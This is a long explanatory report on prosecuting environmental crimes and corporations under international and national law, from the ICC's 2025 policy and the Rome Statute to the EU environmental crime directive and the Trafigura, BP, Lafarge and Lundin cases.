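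Millar adds that scientific models and risk assessments can help show that harm was foreseeable, even while the harm is still unfolding. But many of the Court's crimes require more than foreseeability. In the Ntaganda judgment, which Pereira quotes, the judges held that an accused intends or knows of a consequence only if they regard it as virtually certain, and that recklessness is not enough. Prosecutors could use a model to show what a careful person would have expected, but they would still need evidence, such as a memo or a witness, of what the accused actually knew.

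The policy does not address ecocide or change the Statute's definitions. The Environmental Law Institute also found that it contains little on remedies for damaged land and water, and no clear way to decide when environmental damage is disproportionate to a military advantage.

### The Kakhovka dam

The Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine collapsed in June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The water flooded towns and farmland downstream and destroyed habitats. The loss of the reservoir cut water supplies and threatened the cooling of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the collapse ecocide (Bogensberger 2026, *Can Lawful Military Operations Constitute Ecocide?*).

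Article 8(2)(b)(iv) looks like the obvious charge, since this is an international war and the damage is enormous. Prosecutors would first have to establish who ordered the destruction. They would then have to prove that this person launched an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive damage to nature that was widespread, long-term and severe. The article requires all three of these conditions and leaves them undefined. Scientists will need years to measure some of the effects, such as the salt left in the soil and the loss of species.

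The 2025 policy helps with scientific evidence. Investigators can combine satellite images with water samples and models of the flood, and use research by other organisations. Truth Hounds (2025), a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes, drew on its own investigation of the dam when it advised the Office on the policy and on this article. The policy does not lower the legal threshold, and Millar still considers prosecutions under the article highly unlikely.

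The policy also points prosecutors towards other charges. They could treat the destruction as an unlawful attack on a civilian object, or examine whether it formed part of a crime against humanity such as persecution or extermination. For these charges, they would not have to prove that the damage to nature was widespread, long-term and severe, although they could use the damage to show how grave the crime was. Millar concludes that the policy makes accountability for Kakhovka only modestly more likely. Prosecutors could have brought the same charges in 2023, and they would still need to show who gave the order and what that person intended.

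The new policy would not help prosecute the managers of a company whose dam fails in peacetime because it ignored warnings, however good the evidence against them. In 2019 a mining company's waste dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. Brazil is a member of the Court, but there was no war, and a negligent or even reckless company is not carrying out an attack on a civilian population. Jojo Mehta, who runs Stop Ecocide International, told The Brussels Times that reckless harm in peacetime is the most obvious area the policy cannot reach.

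### A historic policy or a symbolic one?

Mehta nonetheless called the policy a decisive shift. The Common Fund for Commodities, an intergovernmental body that supports commodity producers, described it as a "historic advance". Sarliève and Martini called it a historic signal that could deter executives, and wrote that severe environmental harm "can now be prosecuted as an international crime". The word "now" is as misleading as it was in the 2016 headlines, and Sarliève and Martini themselves say that the policy creates no new crimes.

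Rohini Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, is more sceptical about what the Court can do, describing it as an under-resourced court of last resort that can take on very few cases. Millar also expects a lack of money and states' reluctance to cooperate to limit what the policy achieves. The sceptics have the better case on the likelihood of trials. The policy gives investigators much better instructions than the 2016 paper did, as its supporters say, but the Court still needs money for years of soil sampling and governments willing to hand over suspects.

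In the first year, the Office has not attributed any publicly known charges to the policy. That proves little, because investigations at the Court take years and the Office may be using the new methods in cases it has not announced. The developments in 2026 have mostly been guidance. GCSP's autumn event in Geneva, *Prosecuting International Environmental Crimes* (2026), presented a manual on the subject and encouraged its use. Five organisations, including the University of London's Institute of Commonwealth Studies and TRIAL International, have been developing guidelines for investigators since June 2025, for use in national prosecutions as well as at the Court.

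## Can an international court try a company?

An international court can try a company only if the states that established it have given it that power. The ICC's member states withheld that power in Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute, which limits the Court's jurisdiction to natural persons.

*Corporate Liability under the Rome Statute* (Scheffer, 2016) gives the example of a company manager charged by the Court's prosecutors: Joshua Arap Sang, head of operations at a Nairobi radio station. Prosecutors alleged that he had used coded messages in his broadcasts to help commit murder and forcible transfer after Kenya's 2007 election. The Court could not have tried the station itself, however strong the evidence. The judges ended the case against Sang in April 2016 because the evidence was too weak.

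A company can still feature in a case as the organisation behind a crime. When judges authorised the Kenyan investigation in 2010, they accepted that the organisation whose policy lies behind a crime against humanity need not be linked to a state. Biggs, in *International Criminal Law and Corporate Actors*, points out that none of the criteria discussed in that decision expressly excludes companies. The court's judges could therefore find that a company had planned an attack on civilians, but they would have no power to convict it.

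Companies can also provide evidence. Amnesty International's *Comment on ICC-OTP Policy on Environmental Crimes* (2024) urged the Prosecutor's Office to request information directly from companies and to share the answers with national authorities, which may have wider powers.

### The French proposal of 1998

The Statute nearly went further. At the conference in Rome that drafted it, France proposed giving the Court jurisdiction over legal persons, which the drafters called juridical persons. The compromise text, in the United Nations' *Working Paper on Article 23, Paragraphs 5 and 6* (1998), is dated 3 July, two weeks before the conference ended. Under this text, the Court could have convicted a company only if:

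- prosecutors had charged a natural person as well, and had set out that person's connection with the company in the charges;
- the person was in a position of control within the company, under the law of the state where it was registered;
- the person had committed the crime on the company's behalf, with its explicit consent and in the course of its activities;
- the Court had convicted the person.

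The text covered only corporations whose real or dominant aim was private profit. It excluded states, public bodies, international organisations and registered non-profits. It would have exempted an AI laboratory set up as a non-profit, even if it covered a commercial rival with an equally dangerous model.

The conditions would have protected most companies too. To convict the rubber company whose guards burned down 60 families' homes as part of a government campaign of evictions, prosecutors would first have had to convict one of its managers. A local manager might not have been in a position of control, and a board that set a planting target and asked no questions would not have explicitly consented to arson. If the responsible director had died or stayed out of the court's reach, the case against the company would have failed.

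Several countries supported letting the Court try companies, but the delegates never agreed on it. Per Saland, who chaired the working group, later wrote that the group ran out of time for some of the hardest issues, including this one. Scheffer, who led the US delegation, gives two further reasons. First, too few countries held companies criminally liable at the time. This would have undermined complementarity, because a country with no such law could not keep a case against its own companies away from the Court by prosecuting them itself. Second, the delegates feared that many governments would refuse to ratify a treaty with such a novel provision.

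Lawyers have since disagreed about what the omission proves. In *Kiobel*, a case before the US Supreme Court, Britain and the Netherlands argued in 2012 that states had deliberately excluded corporations from the ICC's jurisdiction. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), Justice Kennedy took the omission as evidence that international law rejects corporate liability, whereas Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought it showed only that national practices differed. Both cases were about civil claims. Sotomayor's reading fits Saland's and Scheffer's accounts better, since neither describes a decision that companies cannot commit international crimes.

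### Organisations and industrialists at Nuremberg

France modelled its proposal partly on the Nuremberg trials. Under the 1945 charter of the International Military Tribunal, the judges could declare an organisation criminal while trying one of its members. In 1946 they did this to the SS, the Gestapo together with the SD security service, and the leadership corps of the Nazi Party. Other courts could then try people for membership, and those defendants could no longer dispute that the organisation was criminal. The declaration itself imposed no penalty. According to Biggs, France wanted the new Court to make similar binding findings, which states would then enforce through fines and confiscation.

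None of the organisations declared criminal was a company. The Allies' courts dealt with German industry by trying the people who ran it:

- In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, and his deputy Karl Weinbacher to death. It acquitted a technician at the firm.
- On 30 July 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted 13 of the 23 managers on trial from the chemical company IG Farben, mainly for plunder and slave labour. The longest sentence was eight years.
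- The next day another American tribunal convicted 11 of 12 defendants from the steel and arms manufacturer Krupp. Alfried Krupp, who owned the firm, got 12 years and lost all his property. The American high commissioner in Germany released him in 1951 and restored the property.

The IG Farben judgment came closest to a finding against a company. *The Liability of Legal Persons in the Future Convention* (2026), a briefing by TRIAL International, which works with victims of international crimes, quotes the judges' conclusion that Farben itself had committed offences against property. The judges wrote that its conduct "cannot be differentiated from acts of plunder or pillage" by officers or soldiers. TRIAL International treats this as a finding that a corporation had committed an international crime. The passage is good evidence that the judges thought a company could commit one, but IG Farben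 was not a defendant and the judges could not punish it. The Allies broke up the company under occupation law, without a criminal verdict against it.

Judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda took a similar approach in 2003, when they tried three men for inciting genocide through the media. They first examined the radio station RTLM and the newspaper Kangura at length, and called them "bullets in the gun", but they could sentence only the men.

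### A newspaper's fine of €6,000

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon (STL) was the first international tribunal to try companies. The United Nations and Lebanon set it up to try those responsible for the 2005 killing of former prime minister Rafik al-Hariri. It prosecuted two Lebanese media companies for contempt of court because they had published information about supposed confidential witnesses.

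The first defendants were the television company Al Jadeed and its journalist Karma Khayat. The judge in the contempt cases held that he could try Khayat but not the company. On 2 October 2014 an appeals panel reversed his ruling on the company. The American Society of International Law quotes the panel's view that the ordinary meaning of "person" in a legal context can include "both natural human beings and legal entities". The contempt rule did not specify which it meant. The panel reasoned that any court has an inherent power to protect its own proceedings, and that the rule only reflected this power. According to International Justice Monitor's *STL Appeals Chamber Decides It Can Prosecute Legal Persons for Contempt*, the judges took the lack of earlier decisions to mean only that no international tribunal had yet ruled on the question. They also thought that corporate criminal liability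 was close to becoming a general principle of international law.

The international lawyer Dov Jacobs called this "backwards reasoning in its purest form". He thought the judges had started from the aim of fighting impunity and then looked for anything that would stop them reading the rule to serve it. His criticism of the first decision is fair. On 23 January 2015, a different panel reached the same result with a better argument in the case of Akhbar Beirut, the publisher of a daily newspaper. Companies could already be punished in Lebanon for interfering with the courts, so a Lebanese company had little reason to be surprised when a tribunal guided by Lebanese law treated companies the same way.

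The tribunal acquitted Al Jadeed but convicted Akhbar Beirut. It initially fined Khayat €10,000, according to *Lebanon* (2015), a statement by the free-speech organisation Article 19, but acquitted her on appeal in March 2016. ASIL's *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Issues Contempt Judgment* (2016) reports that Akhbar Beirut had printed names, photographs and home addresses. The judge convicted the newspaper and its editor, Ibrahim al-Amin, on 15 July 2016 and on 29 August fined the company €6,000 and al-Amin €20,000, out of a possible €100,000 each. Al-Amin paid in August 2018. The company had still not paid that October, according to Naharnet's *STL*, and the tribunal had to remind the Lebanese authorities of their duty to enforce the fine.

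These cases show that an international tribunal can try a company, but they are a narrow precedent. *The New TV S.A.L. Case at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon* (Bernaz, 2014) acknowledged that they concerned contempt, and that the tribunal could try only natural persons for its core crimes. The appeal judges also had to borrow from Lebanese law to decide whose acts counted as the company's, because they found no suitable international rule. The ICC can try people for offences such as bribing witnesses, but its judges could not extend this to companies by interpretation, because Article 25(1) unambiguously specifies natural persons.

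### The African court that does not yet exist

African states have gone much further on paper. In June 2014 the African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would add a criminal section to a planned African Court of Justice and Human and Peoples' Rights. Article 46C would give that court jurisdiction over all legal persons except states. *Article 46C of the Malabo Protocol*, a journal article, describes the provision as the first to give an international or regional criminal court jurisdiction over corporations.

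Article 46C also has rules for attributing fault to a company, which the Lebanon tribunal lacked. Prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that it had a policy of doing the criminal act, and judges can infer such a policy if it is the most reasonable explanation of what the company did. To prove knowledge, prosecutors need only show that someone within the company had the relevant information or should have had it. The information can be divided among several employees.

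This last rule could make a great difference in a large organisation. Suppose an AI developer's testers know that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, while its fraud team knows that members of a terrorist group have opened accounts. Nobody connects the two facts, and the group uses the model to kill several hundred people. A court could hardly find that either team knowingly helped the group, but under a rule like Article 46C it could find that the company had known both facts. The company would escape liability under the French text of 1998 because there would be no guilty manager to convict first.

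The protocol covers 14 crimes, including trafficking in hazardous waste and the illicit exploitation of natural resources. The African court could therefore try a mining company for offences that the ICC's prosecutors, under their 2016 policy paper, can only help national authorities to pursue. But Article 46A *bis* of the protocol bars charges against serving heads of state and other senior officials, so the court could not try the minister who had sold the company its licence while that minister was in office.

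The protocol needs 15 ratifications to enter into force. Human Rights Watch welcomed the first in *Angola Becomes First Country to Join African Criminal Court* (2024), and Ayuko (2026) reports in *The "Impunity Clause" by Another Name* that it was still the only one in June 2026. Ayuko suspects that even with the immunity clause, political leaders are uncomfortable with a permanent criminal court in their region. If so, slow ratification is a poor measure of opposition to corporate liability, but no company is at risk from Article 46C until 14 more states ratify.

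### Companies in the draft convention on crimes against humanity

States are also negotiating a convention on crimes against humanity, based on draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2019. It would require them to make these crimes punishable under their own law and to prosecute or extradite suspects. It would not create a new court, so any trial of a company under the convention would take place in a national court.

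Draft Article 6(8) would require each state to establish the liability of legal persons, which could be criminal, civil or administrative, but only "where appropriate" and subject to its national law. TRIAL International argues that these two qualifications could cancel the obligation entirely. The Commission's commentary supports this reading, because it accepts that a state which convicts companies of other offences may still decide that doing so is inappropriate for crimes against humanity. The UN conventions against corruption and organised crime do not contain the words "where appropriate", so states would have a firmer duty to hold companies liable for bribery than for crimes against humanity.

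TRIAL International proposes a separate article without either qualification. It would require penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. France's condition in 1998 would have required an individual's liability to be established first, but under this article a company's liability would not depend on that.

Governments disagree about whether to have the provision at all. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2023) records that Türkiye wanted to delete it because it did not reflect existing customary law. China said each country should decide the question for itself. France and Canada had suggested giving the subject its own article, but Canada did not mention legal persons in its 2026 amendments. Mexico, which had also supported covering companies, left the Commission's wording unchanged.

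The deadline for these filings was 30 April 2026. Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, counted 64 documents from 62 states and entities. Most proposals on the definition of the crime added prohibited acts, such as forced marriage, but very few dealt with international enforcement. Raman explains that a longer list of crimes gives a state's own prosecutors more power, whereas a monitoring body would let others scrutinise the state. The procedure also favours wording already in the draft, which suggests that the weak provision on companies will probably survive. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Development of the Crimes Against Humanity Convention*, the preparatory committee meets again from 12 to 15 April 2027, and the conference to conclude the treaty will be held in 2028 and 2029.

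### How the Rome Statute could change

The ICC's members could still amend Article 25. Scheffer suggests inserting the words "and juridical" after "natural", with a matching change to Article 1. The states would also have the harder task of deciding who appears in court for the company, what rights it has, how it must produce evidence, and which penalties the Court could impose and enforce. They would need a rule on corporate nationality too, since the Court's jurisdiction can depend on the nationality of the accused.

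Under Article 121 of the Statute, if the members cannot reach a consensus on such an amendment, two-thirds of them (84 of the present 125) must vote to adopt it. It enters into force a year after seven-eighths of the members (110) have ratified it, so 16 could block it by not ratifying. It would then bind every member, including those that had voted against it, although a state that had not accepted it could leave the Court with immediate effect.

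Amendments that change the definitions of the crimes, by contrast, bind only the members that accept them. If a member does not accept such an amendment, the Court cannot apply the new provision to crimes committed by that member's nationals or on its territory. A few states can therefore bring a new definition into force among themselves, but they cannot do the same with an amendment on corporate defendants.

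The seven-eighths threshold has proved very hard to reach even for minor changes. In 2015 the members agreed to delete Article 124, a little-used provision that let new members opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Nearly a decade later, the deletion still had far fewer ratifications than it needed. An amendment exposing companies to prosecution would face much more opposition. Scheffer expects resistance from both the home states of multinational companies and the countries that depend on their investment.

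An amendment would not bind non-members such as the United States and China, but a company from either country could still face charges for a crime committed on a member's territory. Scheffer also considers an optional protocol, which would apply only to members that joined it. The protocol would avoid forcing corporate liability on reluctant states, but it would need nearly all the same technical rules as an amendment and might still require a two-thirds vote to adopt.

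### The case for and against corporate defendants

The best reason to try a company is that it can do something terrible without any one employee being guilty of the whole crime, as with the AI developer's testers and fraud team. If a court can try only individuals, a company may benefit from dividing information among its employees.

Critics reply that adding together what different people knew creates a guilty mind that never existed. This objection is serious for genocide, where the accused must intend to destroy a group, but much weaker when a company is charged with knowingly helping someone else commit a crime. A company can choose who receives warnings, and it would be odd if it could avoid liability by making sure nobody received them all.

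Supporters also argue that a convicted multinational company could usually pay reparations. The ICC's judges can order reparations only from a person they have convicted, and a militia leader like Thomas Lubanga has no money to pay them. But victims can sometimes get compensation without a criminal trial, and a civil court is generally the better place to seek it. In June 2024, for example, a US jury in a civil case found Chiquita liable for financing paramilitaries in Colombia.

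Opponents of corporate liability point out that a company cannot go to prison and that a fine falls on shareholders and perhaps on employees who did nothing wrong. But damages in a civil case fall on the same people, and shareholders also receive the profits when a company's crime makes money. Courts could also suspend a company's activities or exclude it from public contracts, as TRIAL International mentions, and these penalties might matter more to a large developer than a fine.

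A more practical worry is that the company will plead guilty and its managers will go free. That happened after Chiquita's guilty plea in the United States, where none of its executives faced charges. To prevent this, the French text, the Malabo Protocol and TRIAL International's proposal all state that a company's liability does not replace that of individuals. Such a clause allows prosecutors to charge individuals but does not require them to. France's requirement to convict a manager first would have been a real safeguard, but it would also have let the company off when knowledge was scattered across it. Any future treaty would have to choose between these risks, and the case for corporate defendants is strongest if it accepts that a company may be convicted alone.

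The complementarity objection is much weaker than it was in 1998, because many more countries can now convict companies. Scheffer thought in 2016 that it remained a problem in some countries. The Court's small budget is a harder obstacle, since a multinational company could afford to contest every document.

Scheffer concluded that it would be more practical to investigate corporate officers under the Court's existing powers and to develop national criminal law on companies. States with suitable laws might later set up a separate tribunal for corporate crimes. Starting with national law makes sense, since the Lebanon tribunal could judge its two companies only by borrowing rules from national law that already had them.

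## How do national laws convict companies of crimes across borders?

A company cannot itself intend or forget anything, so before convicting one, a court must decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Lawyers call this the attribution of fault. National courts mostly use one of three methods: they look for a guilty person at the top of the company, accept a guilty employee at any level, or ask whether the company itself was badly organised.

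The choice can decide a case. Suppose a chemical company owns a plant beside a town. A pressure alarm on a tank keeps going off, and the shift manager disconnects it, against written company rules, because a shutdown would make the plant miss its monthly target. The tank bursts and the gas kills 70 people. No director knew about the alarm. But head office paid managers bonuses for avoiding shutdowns, and nobody had acted on an internal audit that found disconnected alarms at three other plants. Assume prosecutors can prove the manager was grossly negligent, which in many countries is enough for manslaughter.

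### Directing minds

English courts traditionally convicted a company of a serious crime only if prosecutors could prove the crime against someone who was its "directing mind and will". This usually meant a director, or someone the board had given full control of part of the business. In 1971 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the supermarket chain Tesco to blame a store manager for a misleading price on washing powder, because the manager was too junior to count as the company.

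Under this method the chemical company would probably be acquitted, because its shift manager is even further from the boardroom than Tesco's store manager was. The shift manager could still go to prison. A similar problem ended the manslaughter case against the operator of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Prosecutors could not prove the offence against anyone senior enough. Small firms are much easier to convict this way. In 1994 an English court convicted the company that ran an outdoor activity centre after four teenagers drowned on a canoe trip, because the managing director ran the business personally and was also guilty.

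Britain has since widened the group of people whose crimes can make their company liable. Since 2023 a company has been liable for economic crimes by its senior managers, and in 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend this rule to all crimes. A shift manager at one plant would still be unlikely to count as a senior manager.

### Any employee

Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision against a railroad, American federal courts have held companies liable for crimes by employees of any rank who were acting within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. The shift manager met both conditions, so the chemical company would be guilty of any crime the manager was guilty of.

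The company's written rule against disconnecting alarms would not protect it from conviction. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction even though the employee responsible had disobeyed instructions. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, another appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew, much as the African Union's Malabo Protocol would. Later courts have been wary of applying this approach to crimes that require specific intent.

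In the United States, a company can take every reasonable precaution and still be convicted because one employee disobeyed instructions. Prosecutors address this problem by considering a company's safety and compliance work when they decide whether to charge it and what settlement to accept. This discretion gives them a great deal of power over companies that never go to trial.

### A badly organised company

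The remaining method bases guilt on how the company was run. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and grossly breached its duty of care, and if senior management's part in organising those activities was a substantial element of the breach. Australia's federal criminal code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

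The case against the chemical company would now centre on the bonuses and the neglected audit. Prosecutors would have a good chance of a conviction even if they could not identify who disconnected the alarm. If head office had inspected the alarms regularly and dismissed people who tampered with them, the company should be acquitted, but a court using the American method would still convict it.

Failure-to-prevent offences are a narrower version of the same idea. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone performing services for it pays a bribe to win it business. The company can avoid conviction by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows its own procedures far better than prosecutors do. The offence covers bribes paid anywhere in the world if the company does some of its business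 in Britain. Parliament has added similar offences for tax evasion and, since September 2025, for fraud by people working for large organisations. None of them covers deaths, so they would not apply to the burst tank. In 2017 a parliamentary committee proposed one for human rights abuses, but the government did not adopt it.

Most of the companies convicted under the 2007 Act have been small or medium-sized, even though its focus on organisation is in theory best suited to prosecuting large ones, because it does not depend on how far down the hierarchy the mistake happened. It is easier to show how a builder with 20 employees organised its work than to reconstruct years of decisions in a multinational company.

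### The EU's environmental offences

States have gone further in environmental law than in any other field towards agreeing on common rules for companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on the protection of the environment through criminal law* (Directive 2024/1203, adopted in 2024) requires EU countries to criminalize 20 kinds of conduct, from dangerous discharges to illegal waste shipments. Twelve of these are new since the previous directive of 2008, according to *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203*, an article in the journal eucrim.

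The conduct must be unlawful, meaning it breaches EU environmental law or the national rules that implement it. A permit is no defence if the company obtained it by fraud or corruption, or if the permit itself obviously breaks the law. Most of the offences cover serious negligence as well as intent. If someone dies, the maximum prison sentence must be at least ten years for most intentional offences that can kill and at least five for most of the negligent ones.

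The directive also defines more serious "qualified" offences, which carry heavier penalties. An offence is qualified if it destroys a large or valuable ecosystem, or if it causes widespread and substantial damage, either irreversible or long-lasting, to such an ecosystem or to air, soil or water. According to the preamble, qualified offences can include conduct "comparable to 'ecocide'". The eucrim article credits the European Parliament with their inclusion. International Law Blog's *Articulating ecocide and qualified environmental offences under the Environmental Crime Directive* (2024) treats them as the upper level of a two-tier system and discusses how they fit with a future international crime of ecocide.

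The qualified offences require intent, but the preamble allows national courts to find it even when someone did not want the damage, if that person "accepts the likelihood of causing it" and breaks a particular obligation. A manager who knows that a storage pond will probably leak into a lake, and keeps filling it in breach of the permit, could then be guilty. The ICC's judges require near-certainty that the damage will occur, as they explained in the Ntaganda case, so they would be much less likely to convict the same manager.

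Under the directive, a company is liable if someone in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person lets a subordinate commit it. This combines the directing-mind method with a limited form of organisational fault. Countries can make the liability criminal or administrative, which matters to Germany because its law does not allow companies to be convicted of crimes.

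For the more serious offences, the maximum fine must be at least 5% of the company's worldwide turnover or €40 million, depending on which system the country chooses. For lesser offences, the figures are 3% or €24 million. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €500 million in a country that uses the percentage, and perhaps only €40 million in one that uses the fixed amount. Courts may also be able to withdraw permits, exclude the company from public contracts or wind it up.

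The directive is weaker against careless companies. It requires these levels of fine only where someone in a leading position committed the offence. If the fault was poor supervision, countries must still provide effective penalties but can set a lower maximum.

Countries had until 21 May 2026 to put the directive into national law, a date that Promise Institute Europe's *EU Environmental Crime Directive Deadline* (2026) called a pivotal moment in the fight against ecological destruction. According to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* (2026), 23 countries had not reported complete measures. The directive binds 25 countries, all EU members except Ireland and Denmark, so only Bulgaria and Italy were not on the list. The Commission announced the action on 15 July, the date of its Spanish office's statement, *La Comisión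 toma medidas para garantizar la transposición completa y oportuna* (2026), and gave the governments two months to reply. Some may have passed part of the necessary law, and many already punish serious pollution, so the delay does not leave polluters free to do as they like.

The directive is mainly about damage in Europe. It requires each country to take jurisdiction when the damage happens on its territory and lets countries extend this, for instance to crimes abroad that benefit a company at home. But the conduct must breach EU environmental law or the rules that implement it, and a European company's plant in Africa normally operates under local law. Eight days after the deadline, Eurojust, the EU's judicial cooperation agency, published guidance on cases that cross borders within Europe, according to eucrim's *Environmental Crime Directive Eurojust note on judicial cooperation* (2026).

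The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that includes Britain, Türkiye and Ukraine, adopted its own Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law in May 2025. Linklaters' *EU Council sets fight against environmental crime as key priority* covers both the convention and the directive. Like the directive, the convention has a more serious category for intentional offences that cause disastrous damage. It requires states to make companies liable, though this liability may be criminal, civil or administrative. Countries outside Europe can join, so it could eventually apply more widely than the directive. But it binds only states that ratify it, and its 1998 predecessor never took effect because it didn't get even the three ratifications it needed.

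### The Probo Koala

In 2006 the commodity trader Trafigura used a chartered tanker, the *Probo Koala*, to clean a cheap petroleum product with caustic soda. This left several hundred cubic metres of foul-smelling waste on board. A company in Amsterdam agreed to take it for about €27 per cubic metre, then raised the price to around €1,000 when it realised what the waste was like. Trafigura refused to pay, so the ship took the waste back and eventually delivered it to a newly licensed contractor in Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, which charged about $35 per cubic metre and dumped it around the city in August.

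The Ivorian authorities linked at least 15 deaths to the waste, and more than 100,000 people sought medical help. Trafigura has always denied responsibility for the dumping and denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious illness. Legal proceedings followed in several countries.

| Country | Proceedings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | Criminal case against Trafigura executives and local contractors | Trafigura paid the state about $198 million in 2007 in a settlement that ended the state's action against it. In 2008 a court sentenced the head of the dumping company to 20 years and a shipping agent to five. |
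| Netherlands | Prosecution of Trafigura for illegally exporting the waste and concealing how dangerous it was | A court fined the company €1 million in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the fine. In 2012 the company agreed to pay it, plus €300,000. |
| Britain | Civil claim by about 30,000 residents of Abidjan, then a request for a criminal investigation | Trafigura settled for about £30 million in 2009 without admitting liability. The Environment Agency declined to investigate in 2015. |
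| France | Criminal complaint by victims against Trafigura executives | Prosecutors declined to pursue it in 2008. |

No court tried the company over the deaths. Dutch prosecutors dealt with the events in Amsterdam, and in 2011 a Dutch court refused to make them investigate those in Abidjan. The British agency worried about the cost and difficulty of a case for which it had little expertise. Only the local contractor and the shipping agent went to prison after a trial.

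Trafigura paid more than 100 times as much to settle with Ivory Coast as it paid in the Dutch criminal case. The settlement secured the release of two Trafigura executives who had spent about five months in an Ivorian prison. Many victims received little or none of the money. In 2023 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held Ivory Coast responsible for violating the victims' rights, but it could not rule against Trafigura because it judges only states.

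Cross-border cases can end differently when a law targets how a company is organised. In January 2025 Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court convicted Trafigura for failing to take reasonable measures to prevent bribes paid to an official in Angola. The court fined it 3 million francs and ordered it to pay about $146 million more. Swiss prosecutors had bank records and an official who had taken money, evidence that is easier to present in court than the medical histories of 100,000 people.

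### A disaster nobody intended

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil poured from the well for 87 days. Nobody at BP, which operated the well, wanted this to happen, and it cost the company tens of billions of dollars.

BP's American exploration subsidiary nevertheless pleaded guilty to 14 criminal charges. Eleven were for seaman's manslaughter, one for each worker killed, which requires only ordinary negligence. The company admitted that its two supervisors on the rig had misjudged a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not secure. Under the American method of attribution, their negligence counted as the company's. The other three charges were for polluting the water, killing birds, and obstructing Congress by understating the flow of oil.

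BP agreed to pay $4 billion, a record criminal penalty that included a fine of $1.256 billion. Most of the rest went to restoring the Gulf coast. The company also accepted five years of probation, with outside monitors for safety and ethics. It later settled civil claims by the federal government and the Gulf states for a much larger sum, about $20 billion.

The supervisors were not convicted of any of the deaths. The courts threw out the seaman's manslaughter charges against them because the statute did not cover their kind of job, and prosecutors dropped the remaining manslaughter charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and got probation, and a jury acquitted the other of the same offence. Nobody went to prison for the disaster. It is awkward to hold a company guilty of 11 killings through the conduct of two people who were not convicted of any, but under a narrower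 rule of attribution there would probably have been no conviction for the deaths at all.

### Doing business in a war

Two recent European cases concern companies that knew they were working among armed groups. These cases are the closest national equivalents to what campaigners had hoped to see from the ICC.

The French cement company Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria after civil war broke out. According to ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Jihadists in Syria* (2026), it paid jihadist groups and intermediaries nearly €5.6 million through its Syrian subsidiary in 2013 and 2014. On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism. Impunity Watch's *French Cement Giant Lafarge Convicted of Financing Terrorism in Syria* (2026) reports that Lafarge was the first French company convicted of this crime.

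French law attributes an offence to a company through its governing bodies and representatives. The case against Lafarge met this requirement because the evidence implicated its top executives. The judges found that the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities" (ruling quoted in *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge*, 2026). They sentenced Lafont to six years in prison and a fine of €225,000, and a former deputy managing director, Christian Herrault, to five years in prison. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), in *An unprecedented verdict*, called the decision historic for corporate accountability. They work for Sherpa and ECCHR, the two organisations that filed the original complaint together with former employees.

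The French court fined the company €1.125 million for financing terrorism, the maximum allowed but only about a fifth of what the groups had received. Lafarge and four executives also shared a customs fine of €4.57 million for breaking sanctions. In 2022 Lafarge had pleaded guilty in the United States over its dealings with the same groups and agreed to pay $778 million, mostly as forfeiture. The company and eight co-defendants, including Lafont, have appealed against the French verdict, according to Global Cement's *Lafarge to appeal conviction for financing terrorist groups in Syria* (2026).

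The verdict did not cover a more serious allegation, complicity in crimes against humanity. France's highest court had ruled in 2021 that a company can be complicit if it knows others are committing such crimes and its help makes them easier to commit, even if it doesn't share their aims and only wants to protect its business.

In the Swedish case, prosecutors accuse two former Lundin Oil executives, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, of complicity in war crimes in southern Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They allege that the two men asked Sudan's government to put its army in charge of security around an oil field, which led to the bombing and killing of civilians and the burning of villages. Both men deny the accusations. Swedish courts can try war crimes committed abroad, and in 2022 the country's supreme court allowed the case against Schneiter, a Swiss citizen living outside Sweden. In its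 closing arguments, the prosecution said the company's operations were intertwined with the conflict, according to *Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*.

The investigation took more than a decade and produced a report of 80,000 pages (AFP, *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*, 2026). In March 2026 prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter (Arab News, 2026). The hearings ended on 28 May (Stockholms tingsrätt, *The trial in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes*, 2026). Stockholm's district court had planned to give judgment on 3 December, but it needs more time for drafting. The new date is 17 February 2027 (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026).

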